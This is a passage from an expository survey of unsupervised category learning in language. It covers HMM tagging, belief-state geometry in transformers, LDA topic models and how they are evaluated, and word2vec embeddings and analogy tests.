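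Their explanation is that the tags record only grammar, while interchangeability also depends on meaning. "Friday" and "happiness" are both nouns, but only "Friday" fits well in "on ___ morning". The measure favours Brown clustering, which uses the same evidence from neighbouring words, so it can't show that the Brown clusters are better categories. The choice of human tags also affects the scores. Researchers often reduced the 45 tags to 17 to make the task easier, but a further cut to 13 lowered the scores, partly because the systems had found distinctions between punctuation marks that the smaller set omitted.

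### Better starting points and neural versions

In *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*, Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) argued that the main problem was the starting point. They began with estimates of how likely each tag is for each word, based on the word's endings and neighbours. This raised accuracy from 88.7% to 93.3% on English text with 17 tags. On a much harder Hebrew task with about 3,560 tags, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.0%, and to 89.4% when they also used 10,000 hand-tagged tokens.

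These results are not directly comparable with Johnson's, because Goldberg and colleagues gave the program a dictionary of the tags allowed for each word. If the dictionary allows "fish" to be only a noun or a verb, the model doesn't have to discover either category. The results depended on this dictionary. When it covered only 1,249 words, accuracy fell to 86.4%, even with the better start. Their work shows that EM can refine categories that people supply, but not that it can find those categories from the text alone.

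Human knowledge didn't always help either. Goldberg and colleagues wrote four simple rules about Hebrew word order, for example that a verb normally cannot follow another verb. About 5% of the sentences broke the rules, and adding the rules to the best starting estimates lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.1%.

*Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models* (Tran, Bisk and colleagues, 2016) kept the hidden states but used neural networks to calculate the transition and emission probabilities. This alone raised the V-measure only slightly, from 53.3 for an ordinary HMM to 54.2. Giving the network the spelling of words raised it to 66.1, while letting the transitions depend on all earlier words in the sentence instead raised it to 60.4. The two changes together gave 71.7, compared with 63.0 for Brown clustering. But this best model was still sensitive to its initial weights, and its score fell to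 61.7 when they were drawn from a different random distribution.

### Belief states inside transformers

Today's language models have no explicit list of hidden states, but to predict text from an HMM as well as possible, a model must track how probable each hidden state is given the words so far. This set of probabilities is called the belief state. Unlike the probabilities computed in the expectation step of EM, it doesn't depend on later words.

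Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and a reader joins at an unknown point. The three positions in the pattern are the hidden states, each with probability 1/3. If the reader sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the random digit comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the reader then sees another 1, it must have been the random digit, and the reader knows the position for certain. In general, if η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting x, the new belief is:

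η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the model is in one particular state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from known HMMs. For one HMM with three states, the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations, and found a plane that reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

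They then used a process in which different beliefs often give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31), so the transformer was keeping information that would only help predict later tokens. No single layer contained the whole pattern, and the researchers had to combine all the layers to recover it.

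*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why layers can differ. The formula above updates the belief one token at a time, but attention processes earlier tokens in parallel. In the paper's one-layer transformers, attention added up a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on distant ones. This produced a different fractal, which the feed-forward network then turned into the correct one.

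The final shape seems to depend much less on the architecture. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same belief geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and have no attention. Untrained networks fitted it poorly. Some of their data came from processes that no finite-state HMM can generate but that a few continuous numbers can describe. The networks learned this continuous description, so it may not always be right to look for a list of discrete classes.

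This agreement seems at odds with the unstable states that Johnson found. But Shai and colleagues point out that although infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, each process has one standard minimal description, and they looked for that one. They also knew the hidden states in advance, so they could use regression to confirm that the activations contained the corresponding beliefs. A researcher with only the text would still have to discover the states. The systems were also tiny, with three to five states and two or three tokens.

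Real text presumably has many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained transformers used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. Early in training, they tended to use this arrangement even when the processes were not independent and keeping them separate made predictions worse.

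*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote about 100 million tokens while a hidden variable nudged its word choices. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring and could only move to a neighbouring state. A new transformer trained on this text held enough information to identify the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control model, trained on text where the variable could jump to any state, managed about 52%, so most of this tracking didn't require learning the ring. But only the first model arranged the states in a ring, and the true order fitted its activations best out of the 2,520 possible circular orders.

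Large language models can also learn from a prompt to track the hidden states of an unfamiliar HMM. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long strings of letters from 40 HMMs, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered beliefs about the hidden state with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions shifted to match. The high R² values partly reflect how flexible the probes are, since strings with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high values for most types of HMM. The researchers also chose HMMs whose strings the models could predict well.

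None of this shows which hidden states a language model uses for ordinary text, where the true states are unknown. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for such states in Gemma-2-9B by grouping sparse autoencoder features and checking whether each group formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, while none of three random groups passed this test. The corners of some of the five seemed to correspond to content words and function words, or to first, second and third person, which are close to the categories HMM researchers were looking for. These labels are tentative. In the group for grammatical person, a second language model could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner.

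## Latent Dirichlet allocation: documents as mixtures of topics

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) finds topics in a collection of documents by using only how often each word occurs in each document. A topic is a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced the method in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. Like a hidden Markov model, LDA starts from an imagined process that generates text:

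1. Pick the length of the document, N.
2. Pick the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each of the N words, pick a topic z according to θ, then pick a word w according to that topic's probabilities.

The probability of the proportions, topics and words together is:

P(θ, z, w) = P(θ) × Π P(z_n | θ) × P(w_n | z_n)

A Dirichlet distribution gives a probability to every possible set of proportions that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how mixed the topics are within documents. When α is well below 1, most documents draw nearly all their words from a few topics. When α is large, every document has a similar mixture of topics.

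For example, Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues (2014), in *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification*, describe a document that is 90% biology and 10% mathematics. Suppose the two topics give these probabilities to three words:

| | biology | mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| dna | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| equation | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| study | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The probability that the next word is "equation" is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.0029. The mathematics topic contributes 0.0020 of this, so an occurrence of "equation" has a 69% chance of coming from that topic, even though the document is mostly biology. "Study" is equally likely under both topics, so its chance of coming from mathematics is the document's share of mathematics, 10%.

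### Why the categories are themes

Shuffling the words of a document does not change its probability under LDA, so the model cannot use which words are next to each other, and that is where most of the evidence for parts of speech comes from. A biology paper and a mathematics paper contain roughly the same share of nouns, so a topic of nouns would not help explain why "dna" is common in one and "equation" in the other, but a topic of biology words would. Brown and colleagues got classes of courtroom words and school words for much the same reason when they widened their window to 1,001 words.

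Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles from the Associated Press and named some of them. "Arts" had "film", "music" and "opera" among its top words, and "Budgets" had "tax", "billion" and "spending". The top 15 words of "Education" included "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Haiti", "Manigat" and "Namphy". Manigat and Namphy were presidents of Haiti, so the label doesn't fit these three words, a fifth of the list. Blei and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word "topic" to help intuition, and that they make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing probabilities.

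Ignoring word order also prevents the model from treating a multi-word name as a unit. In an article about a charity, the fitted model split the four words of "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" across several topics.

### One Gibbs-sampling update

A program that fits LDA sees only the words and has to work out the topics. An exact calculation is not feasible, so researchers approximate it. One common method is Gibbs sampling, which here starts from random topics and redraws them one token at a time. If the topics have a Dirichlet prior too, with parameter η, the probability of giving topic k to a token of word w in document d is:

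P(z = k | all other topics) ∝ (n_dk + α) × (n_kw + η) / (n_k + Vη)

Here n_dk is the number of other tokens in the document that currently have topic k, n_kw is the number of other tokens of the same word with topic k in the whole collection, n_k is the total number of other tokens with topic k, and V is the vocabulary size.

Suppose the token is "matrix", which can be a term in mathematics or the material around cells. Of the other nine tokens in the document, seven currently have the biology topic and two have mathematics. In the rest of the collection, 20 tokens of "matrix" have biology and 180 have mathematics. Each topic has 10,000 tokens, V is 10,000, α is 0.5 and η is 0.01. The two scores are:

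biology: 7.5 × 20.01 / 10,100 = 0.015

mathematics: 2.5 × 180.01 / 10,100 = 0.045

Dividing by their sum gives 25% for biology and 75% for mathematics. The document favours biology by a factor of three, but the other uses of the word favour mathematics by a factor of nine. The program draws a topic with these probabilities, updates the counts and moves to the next token. Words that often share documents gradually end up in the same topic, because assigning one of them to a topic raises that topic's count in the document and makes it more likely for the others.

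Unlike Brown clustering, LDA can assign "matrix" to one topic in a biology paper and another in a mathematics paper. A hidden Markov model can separate two uses within the same document, but LDA can hardly do so because it gives neighbouring words no more weight than other words in the document.

### Asking people to find the intruder

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents that were not in its training data. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, instead tested whether people could make sense of the topics. They used two tasks:

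- In word intrusion, a person sees the five most probable words of a topic and one word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and has to pick out the odd one. With "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", this is easy.
- In topic intrusion, a person sees the title and opening sentences of a document along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics, and the person has to find the one that does not belong.

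The team fitted LDA and two related models, probabilistic latent semantic indexing and the correlated topic model, separately to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They used 50, 100 and 150 topics for each model and collection, which gave 18 fitted models. Eight paid online workers did each set of ten tasks.

The correlated topic model had the highest held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons, more than either of the other two models, but it did worst on the human tests. Within all three kinds of model, versions with a higher likelihood tended to score lower on word intrusion. Adding topics usually improved the likelihood, so this is probably because finer topics predict text better but are harder for people to recognise.

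The result is not entirely clear-cut. The correlated topic model looks for topics that occur together, so some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot. Eight workers is also a small number. Hoyle and others later calculated that such a comparison needs at least fifteen people per topic. Still, the finding agrees with Johnson's result for hidden Markov models, where a better fit to the text did not reliably bring the states closer to parts of speech.

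A single word can also cause a low score. One *New York Times* topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words.

### Topics that change between runs

As with hidden Markov models, two runs of LDA on the same text can give different results. In *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016) fitted 40 topics twice to the same posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, changing only the order of the posts. Only three topics had the same top nine words in both runs. More than half shared at most five of their top nine words with the closest match in the other run.

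Some topics are much more stable than others. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, ran LDA 20 times, with 20 topics each time, on about 271,000 short notes that programmers wrote when changing the Firefox browser. They grouped similar topics from different runs and compared their top ten words. Two topics in the same group typically shared about nine of the ten words in the most stable group, about six in the median group, and four or five in the least stable group. The most stable topic was about undoing earlier changes, with words such as "backed", "changeset" and "backout". The least stable had "update", "add" and "changes", which could appear in a note about almost anything. Averaging stability over all topics would hide this difference.

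Comparing only two runs can easily miss a problem. In an experiment from *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024), nine of ten runs on a very simple artificial collection gave the same answer, and the tenth mixed the two topics almost equally in every document. Two runs chosen at random from those ten would agree 80% of the time.

Lancichinetti and colleagues explain why this happens even when the right answer is obvious. They imagine a collection in which each document is entirely in English, French or Spanish, and the languages have no words in common. A model with three topics should find the three languages, but it could instead split English into two "dialects" and merge French with Spanish. If the documents are short and at least about 94% are in English, the wrong model can make the text more probable. With longer documents, the right model makes the text more probable, but often only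 slightly. If each language has 1,000 words and 10% of the documents are in French or Spanish, the two log-likelihoods differ by only about 1%, however many documents there are. There are around 10³⁰⁰ such wrong models, so a search can easily stop at one of them.

They found the same pattern in 23,838 titles and abstracts from six journals in different disciplines. The standard way of choosing the number of topics gave 20 to 30, and with that many, the similarity between runs was only 55%. With six topics, the similarity rose to 70%, but LDA still split the big journals and merged the small ones. With more topics, it separated the small journals but divided the big ones into pieces of similar size, much as EM gave hidden Markov states roughly equal shares of the tokens.

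Their own method first clusters words that appear in the same documents more often than chance would predict, then starts the search from these clusters. On the six journals, its results were almost identical from run to run and matched the journals almost perfectly. So the text did contain stable categories, and the usual search was missing them. But six separate disciplines are easy to tell apart, and most collections have no such clear divisions.

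The number of topics affects stability as well. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, fitted LDA ten times to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and matched each topic with its counterpart in every other run. They measured the distance between the ranked word lists on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common):

| Number of topics | LDA | Four neural topic models |
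|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.39–0.67 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.43–0.63 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.50–0.76 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.56–0.72 |

Chance does not account for all of this, because the runs also differed in other settings. But when the team kept those settings fixed, LDA's stability changed only slightly, and LDA was still the most stable model in most cases.

Topics with different top words can still belong to the same category. A weather topic appeared in all ten runs of one neural model, but its top words ranged from "storm" and "hurricane" to "dvorak" and "southwestward". Someone matching topics by their top words would count this as a failure, while a person reading the lists would probably call them all "weather". Conversely, LDA's document rankings within each topic had distances of about 0.7, so topics with similar word lists could still have very different top-ranked documents.

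### The dispute over coherence scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that could replace them. The most popular one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which divides the PMI of two words by the highest value it could take given how often the pair occurs:

NPMI(w, v) = log [ P(w, v) / (P(w) × P(v)) ] / −log P(w, v)

If two words each occur in 1% of text windows and occur together in 0.1%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 10, and the NPMI is log 10 / log 1,000 = 0.33. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words. Early studies found that this score agreed fairly well with human judgements of LDA and similar models, and researchers later used it for neural topic models too.

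*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All of them reported more coherent topics, but none had used human evaluation. The study then compared LDA with two neural models and asked at least fifteen people about each topic. One neural model had clearly the highest NPMI scores. People did better at word intrusion with that model's topics, but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences they showed between sets of topics did not appear in the human judgements.

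The human tests also gave low scores to some meaningful topics. One *New York Times* topic, which corresponded to property listings, contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker". Another, which corresponded to death notices, contained "condolences", "mourns" and "esteemed". Only 23% of people found the intruder in either.

Two later studies support the criticism. In the first, *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), people saw a topic's keywords and some of its documents, named the category, and then judged how well other documents fitted it. The study rated a topic higher the more closely these judgements matched the model's own proportions. On Wikipedia articles, NPMI had a slightly negative rank correlation with this measure (−0.15), while one person's results correlated with everyone else's at 0.41. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, the correlation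 was 0.01 for NPMI but only 0.09 for a single person, so that comparison is weak evidence about NPMI. LDA did at least as well as the two newer models.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, collected nearly 4,000 judgements from philosophy students on topics from 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. They used a different coherence score, also based on NPMI. Top2Vec had the highest coherence but the lowest accuracy on word intrusion, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%. But Top2Vec came first when the students had to decide whether eight words came from one topic or two. The margins of error were wide, with only five students per task, but the ranking of the models depended on the task.

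### What a list of top words can show

Researchers often name the features of a sparse autoencoder much as they name topics, by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. The two methods are also related mathematically. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive a standard sparse autoencoder objective from a continuous version of LDA. The problems with interpreting topics may therefore also arise when interpreting features.

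If people can label a list of top words, the words have something recognisable in common. But two topics can share the same category. In the example with three languages, anyone could label the top words of both English "dialects" as "English", and a Spanish intruder would stand out at once, although the split between the dialects is arbitrary. People can also label the same topic differently. When Hoyle and colleagues showed people a topic with the keywords "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card", one called it "Individual Protection Laws" and another "Labor Laws and Protections".

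A clear label also doesn't show that a model uses the category. With LDA this hardly matters, because every topic is used to calculate the text's probability. But a sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on a language model's activations, so one of its features could be easy to label yet have no effect on what the language model writes. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Balcells and colleagues did with beliefs about hidden states.

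## Word vectors and analogies

A word embedding gives each word type a vector instead of a class or a set of topics. "Horse" can then be near "cow" in some respects and near "carriage" in others, whereas Brown clustering puts it in only one class. All tokens of "bank" still share one vector, whatever their meaning. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes the work at Google that led to word2vec, the best-known program for learning such vectors.

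One of their two models, skip-gram, uses each word in a text to predict the words around it. The program picks a random window size for each word, up to a maximum of, say, ten words on each side, so near neighbours count more than distant ones. Calculating a probability for every possible neighbour would be slow, because the vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) therefore introduced a shortcut called negative sampling in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each real pair of words, the program makes k false pairs by keeping the first word and drawing the second at random, with common words more likely, and the model learns to tell the real pairs from the false ones. The paper recommends a k of 5 to 20 for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.

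Each word has two vectors, w for when it is the target and c for when it is the context. The model's probability that a pair is real depends on their dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

P(real | w, c) = σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

For each real pair, training tries to increase this quantity, where the sum runs over the k false contexts c′:

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · c′)

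Suppose "cherry" and "pie" have a dot product of 0, so the model gives the pair a 50% chance of being real. The pair is real, so the program moves the vector for "cherry" towards the context vector for "pie". It multiplies the error, 0.5, by a learning rate that starts at 0.025, so at the starting rate it adds 1.25% of the "pie" vector to the "cherry" vector. For a false pair such as "cherry" and "voltage", it subtracts a fraction of the "voltage" vector. "Strawberry" also occurs near "pie" and "sugar", so its vector moves in much the same directions. The vectors for "cherry" and "strawberry" end up close together even if the two words never occur in the same sentence.

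The program also randomly skips many occurrences of very common words, such as "the". This made training 2 to 10 times faster and improved the vectors of rarer words.

### The link to PMI

Word2vec never builds a table of co-occurrence counts, but Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that it approximates one. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text and would occur m times if its words were independent. If the program draws false contexts in proportion to their frequency, it also makes up the pair about k × m times. Writing x for the dot product w · c, the pair contributes this much to the objective:

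n log σ(x) + k m log σ(−x)

The best x is the one at which the derivative is zero:

n σ(−x) − k m σ(x) = 0

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals eˣ, this gives eˣ = n / (k m), and therefore:

w · c = log(n / m) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the textbook table of Wikipedia counts, "cherry" occurs with "pie" 442 times, compared with 21.2 expected by chance. With k = 5, the program would also generate the pair as a false example about 106 times, so 442 of 548 examples, or 81%, would be real. The best dot product is the natural logarithm of 442/106, which is 1.43, and σ(1.43) is 0.81. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times, but the program would generate about 18,650 false examples of that pair, so their best dot product is −1.54.

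Each dot product can reach its best value only if the vectors have enough dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of 36 billion cells, and 1,000-dimensional vectors cannot match them all. With k = 1, the objective was 31% away from its optimum at 100 dimensions and 7% at 1,000. Word2vec also gives more weight to frequent pairs, so it makes most of its errors on rare ones.

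This leaves open which approximation training settles on. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answer this for a slightly simplified word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. The simplified version approximates the objective with a polynomial, weights all pairs equally and uses the same vector for a word as target and as context. Its target is a normalised table of co-occurrences:

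M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

The value is 0 for independent words, 1.82 for "cherry" and "pie", and −2 for two words that never occur together. The PMI of that last pair would be minus infinity, so a method that fits PMI directly wastes much of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur.

An eigenvector of this table is a list of scores, one for each word, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that pattern appears in the table. The cell for any two words equals the product of their scores and the eigenvalue, summed over all the eigenvectors. A 200-dimensional embedding can hold only 200 eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues found that training keeps those with the largest eigenvalues and, when it starts from small random vectors, learns them one at a time, from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The table depends on the text and the settings but not on the random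 seed, so in theory every run should find the same eigenvectors.

They trained both versions on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The three strongest patterns in each corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common topics in an encyclopedia. Another, roughly the eleventh strongest, had "combat", "enemy" and "naval" among its closest words. The hundredth pattern in ordinary word2vec had no obvious theme. Its closest words were "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid".

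### King − man + woman

Word vectors became famous because people could do arithmetic with them. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and add the one for "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues turned this into a test with 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer counts only if it is exactly the expected word, so a synonym is a mistake. They compared four models with 640 dimensions, trained on the same 320 million words:

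| Model | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feed-forward network | 23% | 53% |
| Continuous bag of words (predicts a word from its neighbours) | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Skip-gram reached 65.6% accuracy overall with 1,000-dimensional vectors trained on six billion words. Skip-gram's errors could be close to the right answer. Given the pair "copper" and "Cu", a smaller model correctly paired "zinc" with "Zn" and "gold" with "Au", but paired "uranium" with "plutonium".

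The test also supports the account of training by Karkada and colleagues. In their experiments, word2vec answered 68.0% of the questions correctly, the simplified version 65.1%, and vectors calculated directly from the eigenvectors of the normalised table 66.3%. The same calculation on PMI scored 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative values set to zero. So although PMI may be word2vec's ideal target, in practice word2vec learns something rather different.

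Getting closer to the optimum of word2vec's objective did not reliably improve analogy scores either. Levy and Goldberg used the rows of the shifted PMI table as word vectors, with negative values set to zero. These vectors came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the objective. Their best score on a set of purely grammatical analogies was 47%, compared with 63% for word2vec. On the mixed test of Mikolov and colleagues, they scored 66%, slightly better than word2vec's 62%.

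### Objections to the test

The usual procedure, as Mikolov and colleagues stated, doesn't allow any of the three words in the question as an answer. Linzen (2016) removed this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, and the nearest word was then almost always one of those three. In questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?", it was the word in the position of "king" 93% of the time and the word in the position of "woman" 5% of the time. The difference between "man" and "woman" is usually small compared with the distance from "king" to any other word, so adding it to "king" usually gives a result that is still closest to "king".

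Once "king" is out of the running, its nearest neighbour may well be the right answer, whatever the vectors for "man" and "woman" are. Linzen tested this by leaving out parts of the calculation. The table gives the overall accuracy for three sets of skip-gram vectors that differ in their context window:

| Words on each side | king − man + woman | king + woman | king alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
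| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The full calculation clearly helps, but by less than its accuracy suggests. Plurals were the most extreme case. With a window of five, taking the nearest neighbour of a singular noun gave the correct plural 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction did so 45% of the time. The vectors with the smallest window had the lowest score but gave the strongest evidence of consistent differences between words.

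Accuracy also ranged from 13% to 90% depending on the relation, with high scores for capitals and comparatives and low scores for currencies and adverbs. A consistent vector difference for each relation should also work in reverse, but reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. For US cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%. That may be because a state has many cities, but accuracy for well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though a country normally has just one capital.

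A larger window raised scores on some relations and lowered them on others, so the overall scores barely show its effect. On verb forms such as "decrease" and "decreases", vectors trained with the smallest window scored 70% and those trained with the largest scored 44%. On US cities, the smallest window gave 42% and the largest 68%. Window size similarly changed the classes that Brown and colleagues found.

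In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) argue against using these analogies as a benchmark or as a model of how vectors represent relations. They found that two methods that score better than simple subtraction also depend on how similar the words already are.

Accuracy can stay high even as the differences between word vectors become less consistent. Karkada and colleagues compared differences such as "went" − "going" across about 30 verbs. The part these differences shared came mainly from a few strong eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions captured more of this shared part at first, but later mostly added noise. Accuracy sometimes stayed high anyway, because words are further apart in a larger space and fewer wrong answers lie near the target.

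These objections weaken the more ambitious claims for the test, but they don't show that the vector differences between matched words are random. In direct comparisons, these differences are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but still more alike than the differences between unmatched words.

### Why analogies appear at all

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) worked out conditions under which an analogy is exact. One is that a shifted form of PMI has the same value for every pair of words in the relation. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues suggest why ordinary text would come close to meeting such conditions. They assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. For example,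 if "he" were five times as common near "king" as near "queen", it would also be five times as common near "man" as near "woman".

Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Suppose the log co-occurrence of words i and j, by which the paper means their PMI, is:

0.8 rᵢ rⱼ + 0.4 gᵢ gⱼ

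This leaves out a constant that is the same for every pair and has no effect on the differences between vectors. The formula gives these values:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| man | −0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| woman | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

To get vectors whose dot products match the table, we can give each word the coordinates (√0.8 r, √0.4 g), or about (0.89 r, 0.63 g). "King" is then at (0.89, 0.63), "queen" at (0.89, −0.63), "man" at (−0.89, 0.63) and "woman" at (−0.89, −0.63). These are the corners of a rectangle, and the analogy is exact:

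king − man + woman = (0.89 + 0.89 − 0.89, 0.63 − 0.63 − 0.63) = (0.89, −0.63) = queen

The calculation does not depend on the numbers 0.8 and 0.4. They only determine the rectangle's shape and which attribute a small embedding would learn first.

Korchinski and colleagues use this model to explain four observations about real word vectors. The first is that the strongest eigenvectors already separate words by meaning, which happens in the model because these eigenvectors are the attributes themselves. The second is that analogies improve as the embedding gets more dimensions, and then level off. In the example, a one-dimensional embedding would contain only royalty and could not distinguish "king" from "queen". A second dimension adds gender, and a third would add nothing.

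Third, analogies work better with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio than with the ratio itself. Without the logarithm, the effects of royalty and gender multiply, which creates an extra dimension for the product r × g. "Queen" has a value of −0.60 in this dimension, but king − man + woman comes to 1.81, so the word nearest to the result is "king".

The fourth, and perhaps the most surprising, is that an analogy still works without any of the text in which the paired words, such as "king" and "queen", occur together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found this in 2020. In the model, eight attributes give 2⁸ = 256 words and a co-occurrence table of 65,536 cells. Only 256 cells (0.4%) belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The other cells still record how "king" and "queen" differ in their co-occurrence with other words. Korchinski and colleagues also set the cells for each relation's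 pairs to zero in counts from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell only slightly.

A real language doesn't have a word for every combination of attributes. But in a version of the model with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after the team randomly removed 85% of the words and added noise to the remaining counts. The model also doesn't account for words with several meanings, attributes that form a hierarchy, or continuous attributes such as the time of year.

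### What changes when the vectors are retrained

A word's nearest neighbours are much less dependable than these broad patterns. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018), Wendlandt and colleagues measured a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) recounts that Wendlandt's team then looked for causes of instability in the word's part of speech and number of senses, the text's size and subject, and the algorithm. *Word Embeddings: Stability and Semantic Change* (2020) tested word2vec and two other popular methods, GloVe and fastText, and found that training twice on the same text can give very different results.

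Small changes to the text have a similar effect. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found that including or leaving out particular documents could substantially change which words were close together, especially in small collections. This is a problem for anyone who uses word vectors to study a community's language. Antoniak and Mimno give the example of comparing the words most similar to "marijuana" in sports news, an online science forum and court opinions. A difference between two such lists could reflect different attitudes or only chance variation in one training run. They recommend averaging over many embeddings, each trained on a different random sample of the documents, rather than relying on a single one.

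The instability probably arises partly because a neighbour list depends on very small differences. Suppose a word's tenth and eleventh neighbours have similarities of 0.62 and 0.61, and retraining shifts each similarity by about 0.02 at random. The two will often swap places, and the list will change even though the word has barely moved. A direction that separates male from female words depends on hundreds of words, so errors in their individual positions largely cancel out. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged ten example pairs instead of using one, accuracy on their test rose by about 10 points.

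The theory of Korchinski and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. As the vocabulary grows, the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while the effect of random noise grows only with its square root. With 100 times as many words, the eigenvalues are 100 times larger and the effect of noise is only 10 times larger. Noise can still distort an eigenvector if its eigenvalue is nearly equal to another, because a small change in the counts can then mix the two eigenvectors. This may be one reason the weaker patterns in word2vec are hard to interpret.

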